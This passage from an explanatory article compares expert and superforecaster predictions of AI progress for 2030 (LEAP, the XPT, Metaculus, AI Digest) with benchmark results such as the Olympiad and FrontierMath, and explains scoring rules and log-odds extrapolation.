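# Are AI capabilities already reaching the levels that experts and professional forecasters predicted for 2030?

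## Who made forecasts for 2030 and how they are compared with results

AI forecasting means making numerical predictions about what artificial intelligence will be able to do and when. A forecast may be the probability that something happens by a deadline, the year of a milestone, or the best system's future score on a test. People have made such guesses since the field began. More recently, research groups have started to collect them under written rules so that anyone can check them later, and 2030 is one of the dates they ask about most. Some checking can start before 2030, because a test score or a count of driverless taxi rides may reach the forecast value early.

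The most complete set of 2030 forecasts comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) began in June 2025. FRI also ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) in 2022. Other forecasts come from AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, and Metaculus, a forecasting website. These sources differ in who makes the forecasts, what forecasters gain by being right, and how precisely the questions are worded.

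### The LEAP panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on the first three waves of a survey of 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) sought experts whom a government would consult, and recruited 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. It found them through lists of highly cited authors, top-rated papers at machine-learning conferences, the credits of leading AI models, think tank staff pages and *TIME* magazine's lists of influential people in AI. People on the lists could also recommend others.

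Superforecasters are people who were highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. Most earned the title by finishing in the top 2% of a geopolitical tournament sponsored in the 2010s by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Others earned it on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from events that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. It is much less clear whether this skill carries over to questions about technology five years ahead.

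FRI pays experts $2,000 for a full year of surveys (about $167 per survey), superforecasters half as much, and members of the public $8 per survey. It also awards prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and the median superforecaster spent 90, which is a long time by the standards of opinion research. Panelists explain their answers in writing.

Murphy and colleagues acknowledge several of the panel's weaknesses. FRI recruited from lists of about 4,000 names, and fewer than one in ten took part. People with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about AI, were overrepresented (28% of respondents against 14% of those invited), while employees of the top AI laboratories were underrepresented (8% against 18%). FRI corrects for this by giving some answers more weight than others, and reports that the headline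 results barely change. However, weighting can only correct for measured traits, so it will miss any bias that arises because the people who agreed to answer hold unusual views for some other reason.

Different kinds of experts seem to make broadly similar forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute found significant differences between its four expert groups in 32 of 408 pairwise comparisons, or 7.8%, where chance alone would produce about 5%. It found no consistent tendency for economists to be more sceptical or industry experts more enthusiastic. Superforecasters were indistinguishable from experts on 69% of forecasts, and when the two groups differed, superforecasters usually expected less progress. The public expected less progress than experts on 71% of forecasts.

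Many of LEAP's 2030 forecasts record what panelists thought in the summer and autumn of 2025, and some of them will have changed their minds since. This is because the Forecasting Research Institute did not repeat a question from the first wave until the eighth, which it described in June 2026 in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

### The XPT, the AI Impacts surveys and Metaculus

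The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022, ending a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part, some of them superforecasters and others specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. FRI rewarded them for accuracy and for persuading one another. The XPT is useful mainly because some of its forecasts can already be checked. By mid-2025, 38 of its near-term questions had resolved, and superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate on them overall. However, the tournament was mainly about catastrophe, and AI progress was only one part of it. These results also don't show whether people who do well on three-year questions will do well on eight-year ones. FRI plans to test this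 when the XPT's 2030 questions resolve, according to its *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

AI Impacts has run several surveys, with similar questions, of people who have published at the leading AI conferences. The samples are large and the respondents know the technology, but they have no track record of forecasting it, and the researchers paid them the same whether they turned out to be right or wrong. Their answers also depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation report that language models drafted and researchers checked, gives an example from the 2023 survey. The median date for high-level machine intelligence, meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, came 69 years before the median date for the full automation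 of labour, although most readers would think the two descriptions mean nearly the same thing.

Metaculus, which describes itself as a forecasting platform and public benefit corporation (Metaculus, 2026), is open to anybody who registers and also has a selected group of Pro Forecasters. Forecasters can change their answers at any time, so the forecasts can reflect news sooner than a yearly survey can. The community forecast, which combines all users' answers, has been well calibrated on questions that have resolved, meaning that events it rates at 70% happen about 70% of the time. Sarma and colleagues note that users are self-selected and may be disproportionately keen on technology. They also note that the site must be able to settle every question, so it replaces vague ideas such as "human-level AI" with checklists. A checklist is usually easier to satisfy than the idea itself, which makes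 the forecast dates earlier. Good calibration on next year's questions also doesn't guarantee accuracy on unprecedented events a decade away.

Of the four, LEAP has an advantage for comparing 2030 forecasts with results because its questions specify a measurable quantity and a date, and most panelists gave a range as well as a single figure.

### Medians and the spread around them

For example, FRI asked LEAP panelists what share of all working hours in the United States generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or computer code) would assist in 2030. Each panelist gave three values. The median, or 50th percentile forecast, is the value that the panelist thinks the outcome is equally likely to be above or below. The panelist sees one chance in four that the outcome will be below the 25th percentile forecast, and one chance in four that it will be above the 75th.

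Newspapers quote a figure of 18% for this question. Each expert gave a median forecast, and 18% is the median of those forecasts, so half of the experts gave a lower figure and half a higher one.

A group median is a sensible summary, and Murphy and colleagues note that research on combining forecasts finds it does quite well against more complex methods. But it doesn't show how far apart the forecasters were. If five people answer 17, 18, 18, 18 and 19, and another five answer 3, 9, 18, 30 and 60, both groups have a median of 18, but only the first could be said to expect 18.

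The LEAP experts were closer to the second group. A quarter of them had a middle value of 9% or less, and another quarter had one of 30% or more. Each expert's own uncertainty was typically about as large as this disagreement between experts. The median expert's 25th percentile forecast was 9%, and the median expert's 75th percentile forecast was 28%. So an expert who settled on 18% typically thought that half that figure, or one and a half times it, was quite possible.

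To combine the two, Murphy and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each expert's three values and blended all the curves into one pooled distribution. The middle half of it runs from 7.3% to 34.6%. They then split its variance with a standard identity, the law of total variance. If X is the outcome and F is a forecaster picked at random from the panel, then

Var(X) = E[Var(X | F)] + Var(E[X | F]).

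The first term on the right is the average of the forecasters' own uncertainty. The second is the variance of their mean expectations, which is to say how much they disagree. For the work question in 2030 the shares were 53% and 47%. Over all the LEAP questions on which panelists gave ranges, individual uncertainty made up 49% of the variation and disagreement 51%. If the experts all came round to one view tomorrow and kept their personal ranges as wide as before, roughly half of the spread would still be there. (The exact split deserves some caution, because the fitted curves have to fill in the outer quarters of each forecast, about which the panelists gave no numbers.)

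The ranges also matter for scoring. FRI grades a percentile forecast with a penalty that is lopsided on purpose. Let q be the forecast for percentile τ and y the result. The penalty is

τ × (y − q) if the result is at or above the forecast, and (1 − τ) × (q − y) if it is below.

Suppose that an expert's 25th percentile forecast for work hours is 9%. A result of 14% gets a penalty of 0.25 × 5 = 1.25 points, while a result of 4% gets 0.75 × 5 = 3.75. The penalty is three times as large for the low result because the expert gave a result below 9% only a one-in-four chance. For a median forecast, equal misses in either direction get the same penalty. For yes-or-no questions, FRI uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, so a 40% forecast of something that then happens scores (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36. Both rules are what statisticians call proper, meaning that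 forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that very large prizes for the top few can weaken this incentive by encouraging extreme answers.

For the work question, FRI showed the panelists a starting value of 2% for November 2024, taken from an early draft of an economics paper. A later draft gave a range from 1.6% to 6.6%, and FRI now uses the midpoint, 4.1%. An expert who reasoned "about nine times today's level" was therefore starting from perhaps half the true level. It helps to check what starting value forecasters were using before judging whether results have exceeded their forecasts.

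### Resolution criteria and the kinds of question

Resolution criteria are the written rules for settling a forecast question, and they often largely determine the answer. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and co-author of the LEAP paper, goes through the wording before he considers AI. For a question about the share of US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars, he checks what counts as ride-hailing and whether the engineering body that defines the levels of automation might redefine them. He also notes that the baseline comes from one company, Waymo, which publishes good data, and that its rivals may not.

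His other example is a set of forecasts in which LEAP panelists gave the probability that, by 2027, 2030 and 2040, AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. The institute that awards the prize waits at least two years after publication before accepting a solution, so a proof would have had to be published by the end of 2025 to count by the end of 2027. Mayland put the probability for 2027 at 2%, which reflects this rule rather than his view of how good AI is at mathematics.

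Many LEAP questions concern a quantity on a date, such as the share of work hours in 2030 or the highest score on FrontierMath by the end of 2030. FrontierMath is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks used to score AI models, and consists of very hard mathematics problems. The share of work hours could reach a value in 2026 and fall below it by 2030, whereas the highest score can never fall. FRI therefore raised the few FrontierMath forecasts that were below 19%, because a model had already achieved that score.

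Other questions are about when an event will happen. Metaculus and AI Impacts often ask for the year directly. LEAP usually fixes the years and asks how likely the event is by each one, as with the Millennium problems. Sarma and colleagues report that changing how a question is framed, while keeping the same definition, can shift the estimated date by 10 to 15 years. It is therefore risky to compare a "by what year" answer from one survey with a "how likely by 2030" answer from another.

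Where nobody collects data, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) relies on the judgement of a later panel. In the first wave, it described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress and asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each one as the best match for the world at the end of 2030. The answers are forecasts of opinion and can be misread. A forecaster who answers 25% for a scenario may be confident that a quarter of a divided panel will choose it, or may see a one in four chance that the entire panel will. Only in the second case is 25% the probability of the scenario. Readers of FRI's *Introducing LEAP* pointed out an error of this kind in how the results were presented, and FRI revised both the post and the report.

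Even carefully drafted questions can be ambiguous. FRI dropped one about AI in school classrooms from its analysis after finding that panelists had read it in opposite ways.

### What "reached early" can mean

A person who claims in 2026 that AI has already reached a 2030 forecast may have any of three things in mind.

AI is usually said to have reached a 2030 forecast when a measured result matches the panel's median for that year. For the work question, this would be a survey finding that generative AI assists 18% of US work hours. The comparison is fair only if the survey measures what the resolution criteria describe. A company's test of its own model, or a poll that asks whether people used AI at all last week, may produce a number that matches the forecast but measures something else.

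A weaker claim is that a result is ahead of the panel's interim forecast. LEAP often asks about 2027 as well as 2030. The median expert predicted that driverless taxis would account for 7.3% of trips in 2027 and 20% in 2030. If the actual share in 2027 were 10%, it would be ahead of the 2027 forecast but only half of the 2030 forecast.

Formal resolution is stricter because it requires the organisation that asked the question to apply its criteria and record an answer. This can come long after a result is reported, as with the two-year wait for a Millennium problem. A question about whether something will happen by 2030 can resolve as yes at any time before the deadline, but as no only once the deadline has passed. A question about the best score by the end of 2030 stays open until then, even if the score passes the median forecast years earlier.

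None of these proves by itself that a forecaster was wrong. A forecaster who gives a median of 18% is saying there is an even chance of a higher result. If the share of assisted work hours in 2030 is 25%, it will be above the median but still within the range of the typical expert, who gave a one-in-four chance to anything above 28%. For a well-calibrated panel, about half of all outcomes should be above its medians and about a quarter above its 75th percentiles. Clearly higher shares across many questions would be evidence against the panel.

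If the best score on a benchmark passes the 2030 median forecast in 2026, that is harder to reconcile with the original forecast than if it passes the median in December 2030, because the best score cannot fall and has four more years to rise. In such cases, the forecast's 75th percentile is a better comparison than the median, where it is available.

However, the questions are not independent. Faster progress in AI generally would raise mathematics scores, coding scores and use at work together, so ten forecasts that prove too low might reflect a single mistake about the pace of progress. Checking in 2026 also creates a bias, because results can already exceed 2030 forecasts that were too low, while most forecasts that were too high can't be proved wrong until their deadlines pass. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* discusses a case where forecasts were too high.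 Forecasters had expected scores near 90% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, and the best models of 2025 fell short.

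## Forecasts from 2022 and 2024 that have already come due

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which the world's best secondary-school mathematicians write proofs for six problems. In 2022, FRI asked participants in the XPT when an AI system would win a gold medal there. The median expert answered 2030, and the median superforecaster gave a later year. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced gold-level results in July 2025.

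Each company's system solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for gold that year. Both systems worked from the ordinary wording of the problems and kept to the students' time limits. The Olympiad's own coordinators marked DeepMind's proofs, while three former medallists chosen by OpenAI marked OpenAI's. Neither system was a registered contestant, so strictly speaking neither won a medal. These doubts matter less since the 2026 contest. According to *Hurtling through 2026*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, every model failed on the sixth problem, usually the hardest, in 2025, but several AI systems got a perfect 42 in July 2026.

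The result came roughly five years before the experts' median date. How bad the forecast was depends on the probability participants gave to a date that early. The Forecasting Research Institute puts this at 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters.

### The tournament's other AI tests

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has compared forecasts with outcomes for 38 of the XPT's 172 questions, including the Olympiad question and three about scores on AI benchmarks. The benchmarks were MATH (problems from American high-school mathematics contests), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension questions about long texts). Language models did better than participants expected on all three. The table gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to the results, according to FRI.

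| Test | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If these are the chances of a score at least as high as the actual one, the experts' record is poor but not absurd. However, all four results fell on the same side of the forecasts. A single mistake about the pace of AI could explain that, but it would have to be fairly large. The superforecasters gave lower probabilities than the experts in every row, so the two groups differed on AI even though their accuracy over all 38 questions was similar.

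The same participants who underestimated AI progress were much too optimistic about climate technology, so general caution about new technology does not explain their errors on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute found that hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

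Individual participants in the tournament easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but they didn't beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that current trends would continue. FRI points out that this is partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that move slowly. The no-change rule would have done very badly on the AI benchmarks, though. The median of participants' answers was considerably more accurate than individual answers and slightly more accurate than the no-change rule, but there was no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation.

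FRI had also hoped to learn whose views on the distant future deserve more trust. If the participants with the best short-term record had all been relaxed about human extinction, or all alarmed, that would have been informative. Instead, the correlations between short-term accuracy and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This is a weak test, because the 38 questions ranged from bioweapons to solar power and few of them concerned AI. But it means that nobody can use the results so far to settle the tournament's larger disagreements. One of these is about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, to which superforecasters gave 1% and AI experts 9%. Only five AI experts answered that question, according to Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*

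### Earlier warnings

The XPT's participants could have known that forecasts of benchmark scores tended to be too low. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest in which superforecasters at Hypermind, a forecasting company, predicted scores for June 2022, the month the XPT began. According to Planned Obsolescence, a blog about the future of AI, they expected the best MMLU score to rise from 44% to 57%, but it reached 68%. On MATH, they expected about 13% and thought anything above 20% was extremely unlikely, but the best model scored 50%.

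Steinhardt had expected slower progress on MATH than the superforecasters did, and he believed most of his colleagues would have predicted even slower progress. His next forecasts, published in mid-2022 for July 2023, were much better. The MATH result landed at his 41st percentile and the MMLU result at his 66th, about where a well-calibrated forecaster's results should land. Sarma and colleagues report that, across all the contests, Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated and Hypermind's superforecasters underestimated progress the most.

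AI Impacts found a similar pattern when it asked about tasks instead of scores. Researchers who answered its 2016 survey were reasonably well calibrated overall, although progress was slower than they expected in games and robotics and faster in language. In its mid-2022 survey, researchers expected AI to take years to be able to write an essay for a high-school history class, or answer easily searchable questions better than an expert. According to Planned Obsolescence, ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do both within months. That judgement is more subjective than a benchmark score, because someone has to decide what counts as a good essay.

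### The cost of the largest training run

FRI also asked XPT participants how much developers would spend on compute, or processing power, in the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. This may be the tournament's worst forecast. Planned Obsolescence reports that both groups expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost only $100 million to $180 million. For 2024, the median superforecaster said $35 million and the median expert $60 million, according to Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs*. (The experts here include specialists in other risks, because only five to seven AI specialists answered.)

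The superforecasters' figure for 2024 was probably already too low when they gave it. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 by August 2022 but did not release it until March 2023. Hadshar cites estimates from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, that the training cost between $43 million and $50 million. Forecasters outside OpenAI could hardly have known this in October 2022. Any forecast of the frontier is difficult because the most advanced system is often secret.

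A hidden starting point can't explain why participants expected spending to grow so slowly afterwards. Hadshar calculates in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that the superforecasters' medians for 2024 and 2050 imply that spending would double every 8.4 years. At that rate, the largest training run of 2050 would cost about $300 million. Epoch extrapolated from past spending and expected growth of 34% to 91% a year, while the superforecasters' range was 6% to 11% and the experts' was 6% to 20%.

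Spending seems to have reached the level forecast for 2030 already. It is hard to say exactly when, since developers rarely publish what a training run cost. Metaculus' *Most expensive AI training run by year* records a result of $178 million for the first year in the question, which is at the top of the XPT range for 2030. Computation has grown quickly too. On a question about the largest amount ever used in a training run, Metaculus' *Maximum compute used in AI training* gives results of 31,700 and 321,000 petaFLOPS-days for two successive deadlines, a tenfold rise. (A petaFLOPS-day is a day of work at a million billion calculations per second.)

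Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that the largest models of 2030 will require investments of hundreds of billions of dollars if current trends continue. This figure isn't quite comparable with the XPT forecast, because an investment can include data centres that a company uses for years, whereas XPT participants were forecasting spending on a single experiment. Epoch's figure is also an extrapolation, which could prove wrong if chips or electricity run short or investors lose patience. But the two figures differ by a factor of a thousand or more, and accounting is unlikely to explain much of that.

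Hadshar found from the participants' written reasons that those with low forecasts usually multiplied the current training cost by a modest number, while those with high forecasts started from what a large company or a national project could afford. The low forecasters argued that training costs had been stable at about $10 million for several years and that big companies were cutting costs. Some thought that a shortage of text would keep language models small, or that better algorithms and cheaper chips would offset any growth in size. Others thought companies had been spending for status. The high forecasters argued that rich competitors had strong reasons to outspend one another and that AI would pay for its own development as it became more useful.

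Several of the arguments for low spending were reasonable in 2022. Chips did get cheaper and algorithms did improve. But the forecasters who made these arguments overlooked that a company that can train a given model for less may choose to train a larger one for the same money or more. The claim about stable costs was out of date. Some of the hardware price forecasts were also out of date, because participants used old data and unknowingly predicted that computing would cost more in the future than it already did. Hadshar notes that by 2023 the price of computing was outside the XPT's 90% range for 2024.

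Discussion may have made the cost forecasts worse. A reader of the post on Planned Obsolescence found in FRI's full account of the tournament that experts began with much higher figures than superforecasters, then lowered them after talking to other participants. Superforecasters raised theirs by less. Another reader suspected groupthink among superforecasters, and their forecasts of when advanced AI would exist give this some support. Hadshar reports that the standard deviation of those forecasts shrank by 38% among superforecasters during the tournament but grew by 35% among AI experts. However, people also converge when they learn from one another, and only nine AI experts answered that question.

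### The survey of forecasts for the end of 2025

A later group came much closer. According to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, 421 people answered its survey, which ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and asked for the best scores AI would achieve on five benchmarks by the end of 2025. Epoch AI later published the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

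| Benchmark | Tasks | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Score at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning research problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Everyday computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

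On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the AI's starting code and a score of 1 matches a human expert. The final figure is less reliable than it looks because it comes from one model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks, and other new models might have done better. The OSWorld scores of 24.5% and 72.6% are not really from the same test, because its maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025 and about a tenth of the tasks depend on live websites.

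Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Depending on the benchmark, 70% to 87% of the ranges contained it. The average across the five benchmarks was 81%, very close to the 80% expected from perfect calibration. However, only 127 to 149 people gave a usable range for each benchmark, and they may have been more careful than the other respondents.

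The FrontierMath forecast missed by less than a point, but much of that accuracy was luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported that it had scored about 25%, up from a previous best of 2%. AI Digest notes that this result already exceeded the median forecast submitted before the announcement, even though those forecasts were for a year later. Epoch AI found that the median was around 30 points too low before the announcement and around 10 points too high after it. The overall forecast of 40% was accurate because it combined these two sets of answers.

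Some of the later overshoot may reflect a discrepancy between two evaluations of the same model. OpenAI's own evaluation produced the 25% score, while Epoch, whose measurements decided the question, got at most about 19%. Forecasters who added expected progress to OpenAI's figure therefore started too high. The discrepancy also matters for longer forecasts on the same benchmark, including the LEAP experts' median of 75% for the end of 2030.

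The largest error was on Cybench, at 20 points. Epoch AI suggests two reasons, based on the few dozen explanations that respondents wrote. Many people hadn't extrapolated the existing trend and had reasoned that professional security tasks sounded hard. Others thought companies would be reluctant to report high scores, since a model that does well on Cybench might also help criminals and attract regulators. Because the question was about the best score that anyone would report, a respondent with this second view could predict AI's capabilities perfectly and still give a low number.

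The organisers also contributed to the error. They told respondents that the best score so far was 35%, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. Starting from 45%, a respondent who expected a 27-point rise would have forecast 72% instead of 62%, which would have halved the error.

### Why the later forecasts were closer

These respondents probably did better partly because they were forecasting only about a year ahead. XPT participants were forecasting an Olympiad result almost three years away, and small errors in a growth rate compound. But a short range doesn't ensure a good forecast. Hypermind's superforecasters also looked only a year ahead in 2021, and they expected a score of 13% on a test where the actual score was 50%.

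The later group may also have relied more on trends. Epoch AI noticed that respondents with middling forecasts on RE-Bench tended to start from past rates of improvement, and that the Cybench forecasts went wrong where people didn't. On MATH, though, extrapolation would have misled forecasters in 2021. The best model had scored about 7% when the benchmark came out that January, and its creators observed that accuracy was rising very slowly as models got larger. That trend did not suggest that accuracy would reach 50% eighteen months later. Trends are more useful when there are several years of results and developers keep using methods like those that produced them. People who answered late in the 2024 survey could also draw on the very recent o3 announcement, which showed how fast scores could rise.

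The respondents were also an unusual group. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. About three quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Because the group expected rapid progress, its forecasts would look good in a year of rapid progress whether or not its members had any special knowledge.

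That can't be the whole explanation, because Epoch AI found that respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 scored slightly lower on the benchmark questions than those who expected it later, by a margin that could easily be chance. It seems more likely that people who read newsletters about AI knew current scores better and had already seen several forecasts turn out too low. Steinhardt's own improvement after 2021 fits this, as do the old prices and costs behind some of the XPT's worst answers. If so, LEAP's panelists should have an advantage over the XPT's, since they gave their first forecasts in 2025 and FRI supplied starting values. But they were still forecasting five years ahead, which gives an error in the expected rate of progress much longer to grow.

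The later group did less well on questions that weren't about benchmarks. The median respondent expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it reached $30.4 billion. An out-of-date starting value again caused part of the error. The survey's figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but tripling Epoch AI's estimate would have given $19.2 billion, so most of the error would have remained. Respondents overestimated the share of Americans who would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, expecting 2% when about 0.6% did.

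## FrontierMath: the median forecast of 75% by the end of 2030

The median LEAP expert predicted that the best AI model would score 75% on FrontierMath by the end of 2030. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% in June 2026, four and a half years before that date, but on a version of the benchmark in which Epoch AI, which runs it, had just corrected a large share of the problems. FRI's rules for settling the question use the uncorrected problems. The best reported score on those is 52%, and it may be impossible for any model to reach 75%.

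### What the problems are like and how Epoch marks them

Mathematicians wrote the problems for the benchmark, and nearly all the problems are unpublished. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take several days.

Epoch sorts the problems into tiers by difficulty. Murphy and colleagues describe Tier 1 as the level of a very good undergraduate or an Olympiad contestant, and say that Tier 2 needs a graduate education and Tier 3 needs a specialist. Half the problems were in Tier 2 and a quarter in each of the others. In March 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini solved 15.6% of Tier 1, 6.8% of Tier 2 and 5.8% of Tier 3. Epoch later added Tier 4, a set of research-level problems that could take an expert weeks or months. FRI's question covers only Tiers 1–3, so Tier 4 scores don't count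 toward it, although they get most of the publicity.

Every problem has a definite answer, often a whole number or an algebraic expression. The model can run code while it works, and it submits its answer as a short program that Epoch's software runs and checks. Each correct answer earns one point, with no partial credit. The model may read and write up to a million tokens (fragments of words) in total on each problem, and it must answer once it has used 660,000.

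This makes marking easy and objective, and the problem writers tried to keep the chance of a lucky guess below 1%. But a model can get credit without a proof, for example by computing some small cases, spotting a pattern and assuming it holds. When GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 Tier 4 problems in January 2026, the mathematicians who reviewed its solutions were mostly positive, but some complained that its explanations were imprecise, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. A high score is therefore weaker evidence than a new proof, though new proofs from AI have their own problems, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes.

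### What the panel expected

FRI told the panelists that OpenAI's o4-mini had the best score in April 2025, 19%. It asked them to forecast the highest score by the end of 2025, 2027 and 2030.

| Forecast | End of 2025 | End of 2027 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 31% | 55% | 75% |
| Middle half of the experts' medians | 27.3–37.5% | 41.3–70% | 60–90% |
| Typical expert's own 25th to 75th percentiles | 23.3–41.3% | 38–70% | 51.6–93% |
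| Median member of the public | 27% | 38% | 50% |

A quarter of the experts gave a median forecast of 60% or less for 2030, and 23% expected at least 90%, which FRI counts as saturation. Superforecasters gave similar answers.

The experts with high forecasts often reasoned from progress on older benchmarks. One noted that MATH scores had risen from 7% in 2021 to 72% in 2023 and 90% in 2024, and thought that 70% to 80% or more on FrontierMath was plausible by 2028. Others argued that mathematics suits language models because a computer can check the answers, so developers can easily reward a model for correct answers during training. They also expected gains from letting models do more computation on each problem.

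Forecasters who gave low estimates thought that developers would run short of suitable training data, because there are few written records of how mathematicians work through hard problems. Some believed that the fastest progress was over. One mathematician doubted that language models would ever excel at complex mathematics, believing that it requires a creativity that doesn't come from patterns in language. Others didn't expect AI companies to care much about this benchmark.

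### The scores since April 2025

For a while, the panel's forecast for 2025 looked almost exactly right. Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 29% in August 2025, and that was still the record when FRI published the LEAP paper in November. By the end of the year, the record had risen to 40.7%, according to Epoch AI, and this was the figure used to resolve the end-2025 survey.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro then reportedly raised the record from 50% to 52%, the last record on the uncorrected problems. This figure is less reliable than the others because it comes from Tech Jack Solutions, a website that questioned whether Epoch had run the test independently. If the figure is correct, AI had passed the public's median forecast for 2030 before Epoch corrected the problems.

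Epoch released the corrected problems on 12 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 then scored 87% on Tiers 1–3, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Of the 295 corrected problems in these tiers, 285 are private and used for scoring, so the standard error is about 2 percentage points. The score is 12 points above the median forecast, too large a gap to be due to chance, but it is below the 90% that FRI counts as saturation.

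Progress on Tier 4 has been even faster. The best score was about 5% when Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, according to the technology outlet QbitAI. Murphy and colleagues give 8.3% for September, and GPT-5.2 Pro scored 31% in January 2026. On the corrected problems, Claude Fable 5 scored 88%, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 97.6% in September 2026, solving 40 of the 41 private problems.

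Claude Fable 5 did about as well on Tier 4 as on Tiers 1–3, which is odd because Tier 4 is supposed to be much harder. Tier 4 may still be somewhat harder for it, since the tier has only 41 problems and the standard error on its score is about 5 points. The things that make a problem hard for a mathematician, such as needing to know several distant fields, may also matter less for a model trained on text about all of them. GPT-6 Astra would probably beat 87% on Tiers 1–3 as well, but OpenAI's announcement includes only its Tier 4 score.

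### How far ahead of the forecast

To say how early a score arrived, we need to know what the forecast implied for the years before 2030. Benchmark scores usually follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach 100%, so a straight line from 19% to 75% is a poor choice. A standard solution is to convert each score p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which turns a logistic S-curve into a straight line.

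In log-odds, 19% is −1.45 and 75% is 1.10. A straight line between them over the 68.5 months from mid-April 2025 to the end of 2030 rises by 2.55 / 68.5, or about 0.037 a month. At the end of 2025, after 8.5 months, it reaches −1.13, or 24%. The actual score was 40.7%, or −0.38 in log-odds, which the line doesn't reach until September 2027. By this calculation, AI was about twenty months ahead of the forecast at the end of 2025.

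That is unfair to the panel, who never predicted steady progress. Their median for the end of 2025 was 31%, above the line's 24%. If we join the panel's medians for 2025, 2027 and 2030 with straight lines in log-odds, the forecast reaches 40.7% in early November 2026, so AI was ten months ahead instead of twenty.

The panel's medians imply a rise of 0.076 a month in 2025, 0.042 a month over the next two years and 0.025 a month after that, a slowdown of about two thirds. The actual rise was 0.126 a month from April to December 2025. If that rate had continued, the score would have reached 75% around the end of 2026.

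The 2025 result of 40.7% was higher than the median forecasts of more than three quarters of the experts, but just below the typical expert's 75th percentile of 41.3%. The gap widened in 2026. The panel's forecast path reaches 52% in October 2027, but GPT-5.5 Pro had reached that score on the uncorrected problems by June 2026 at the latest. The later score of 87% was far above the typical expert's 75th percentile for the end of 2027, which was 70%, but below the 93% for the end of 2030. The typical expert therefore thought there was at least a one-in-four chance of a score above 87% by the end of 2030.

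### The errors in the problems

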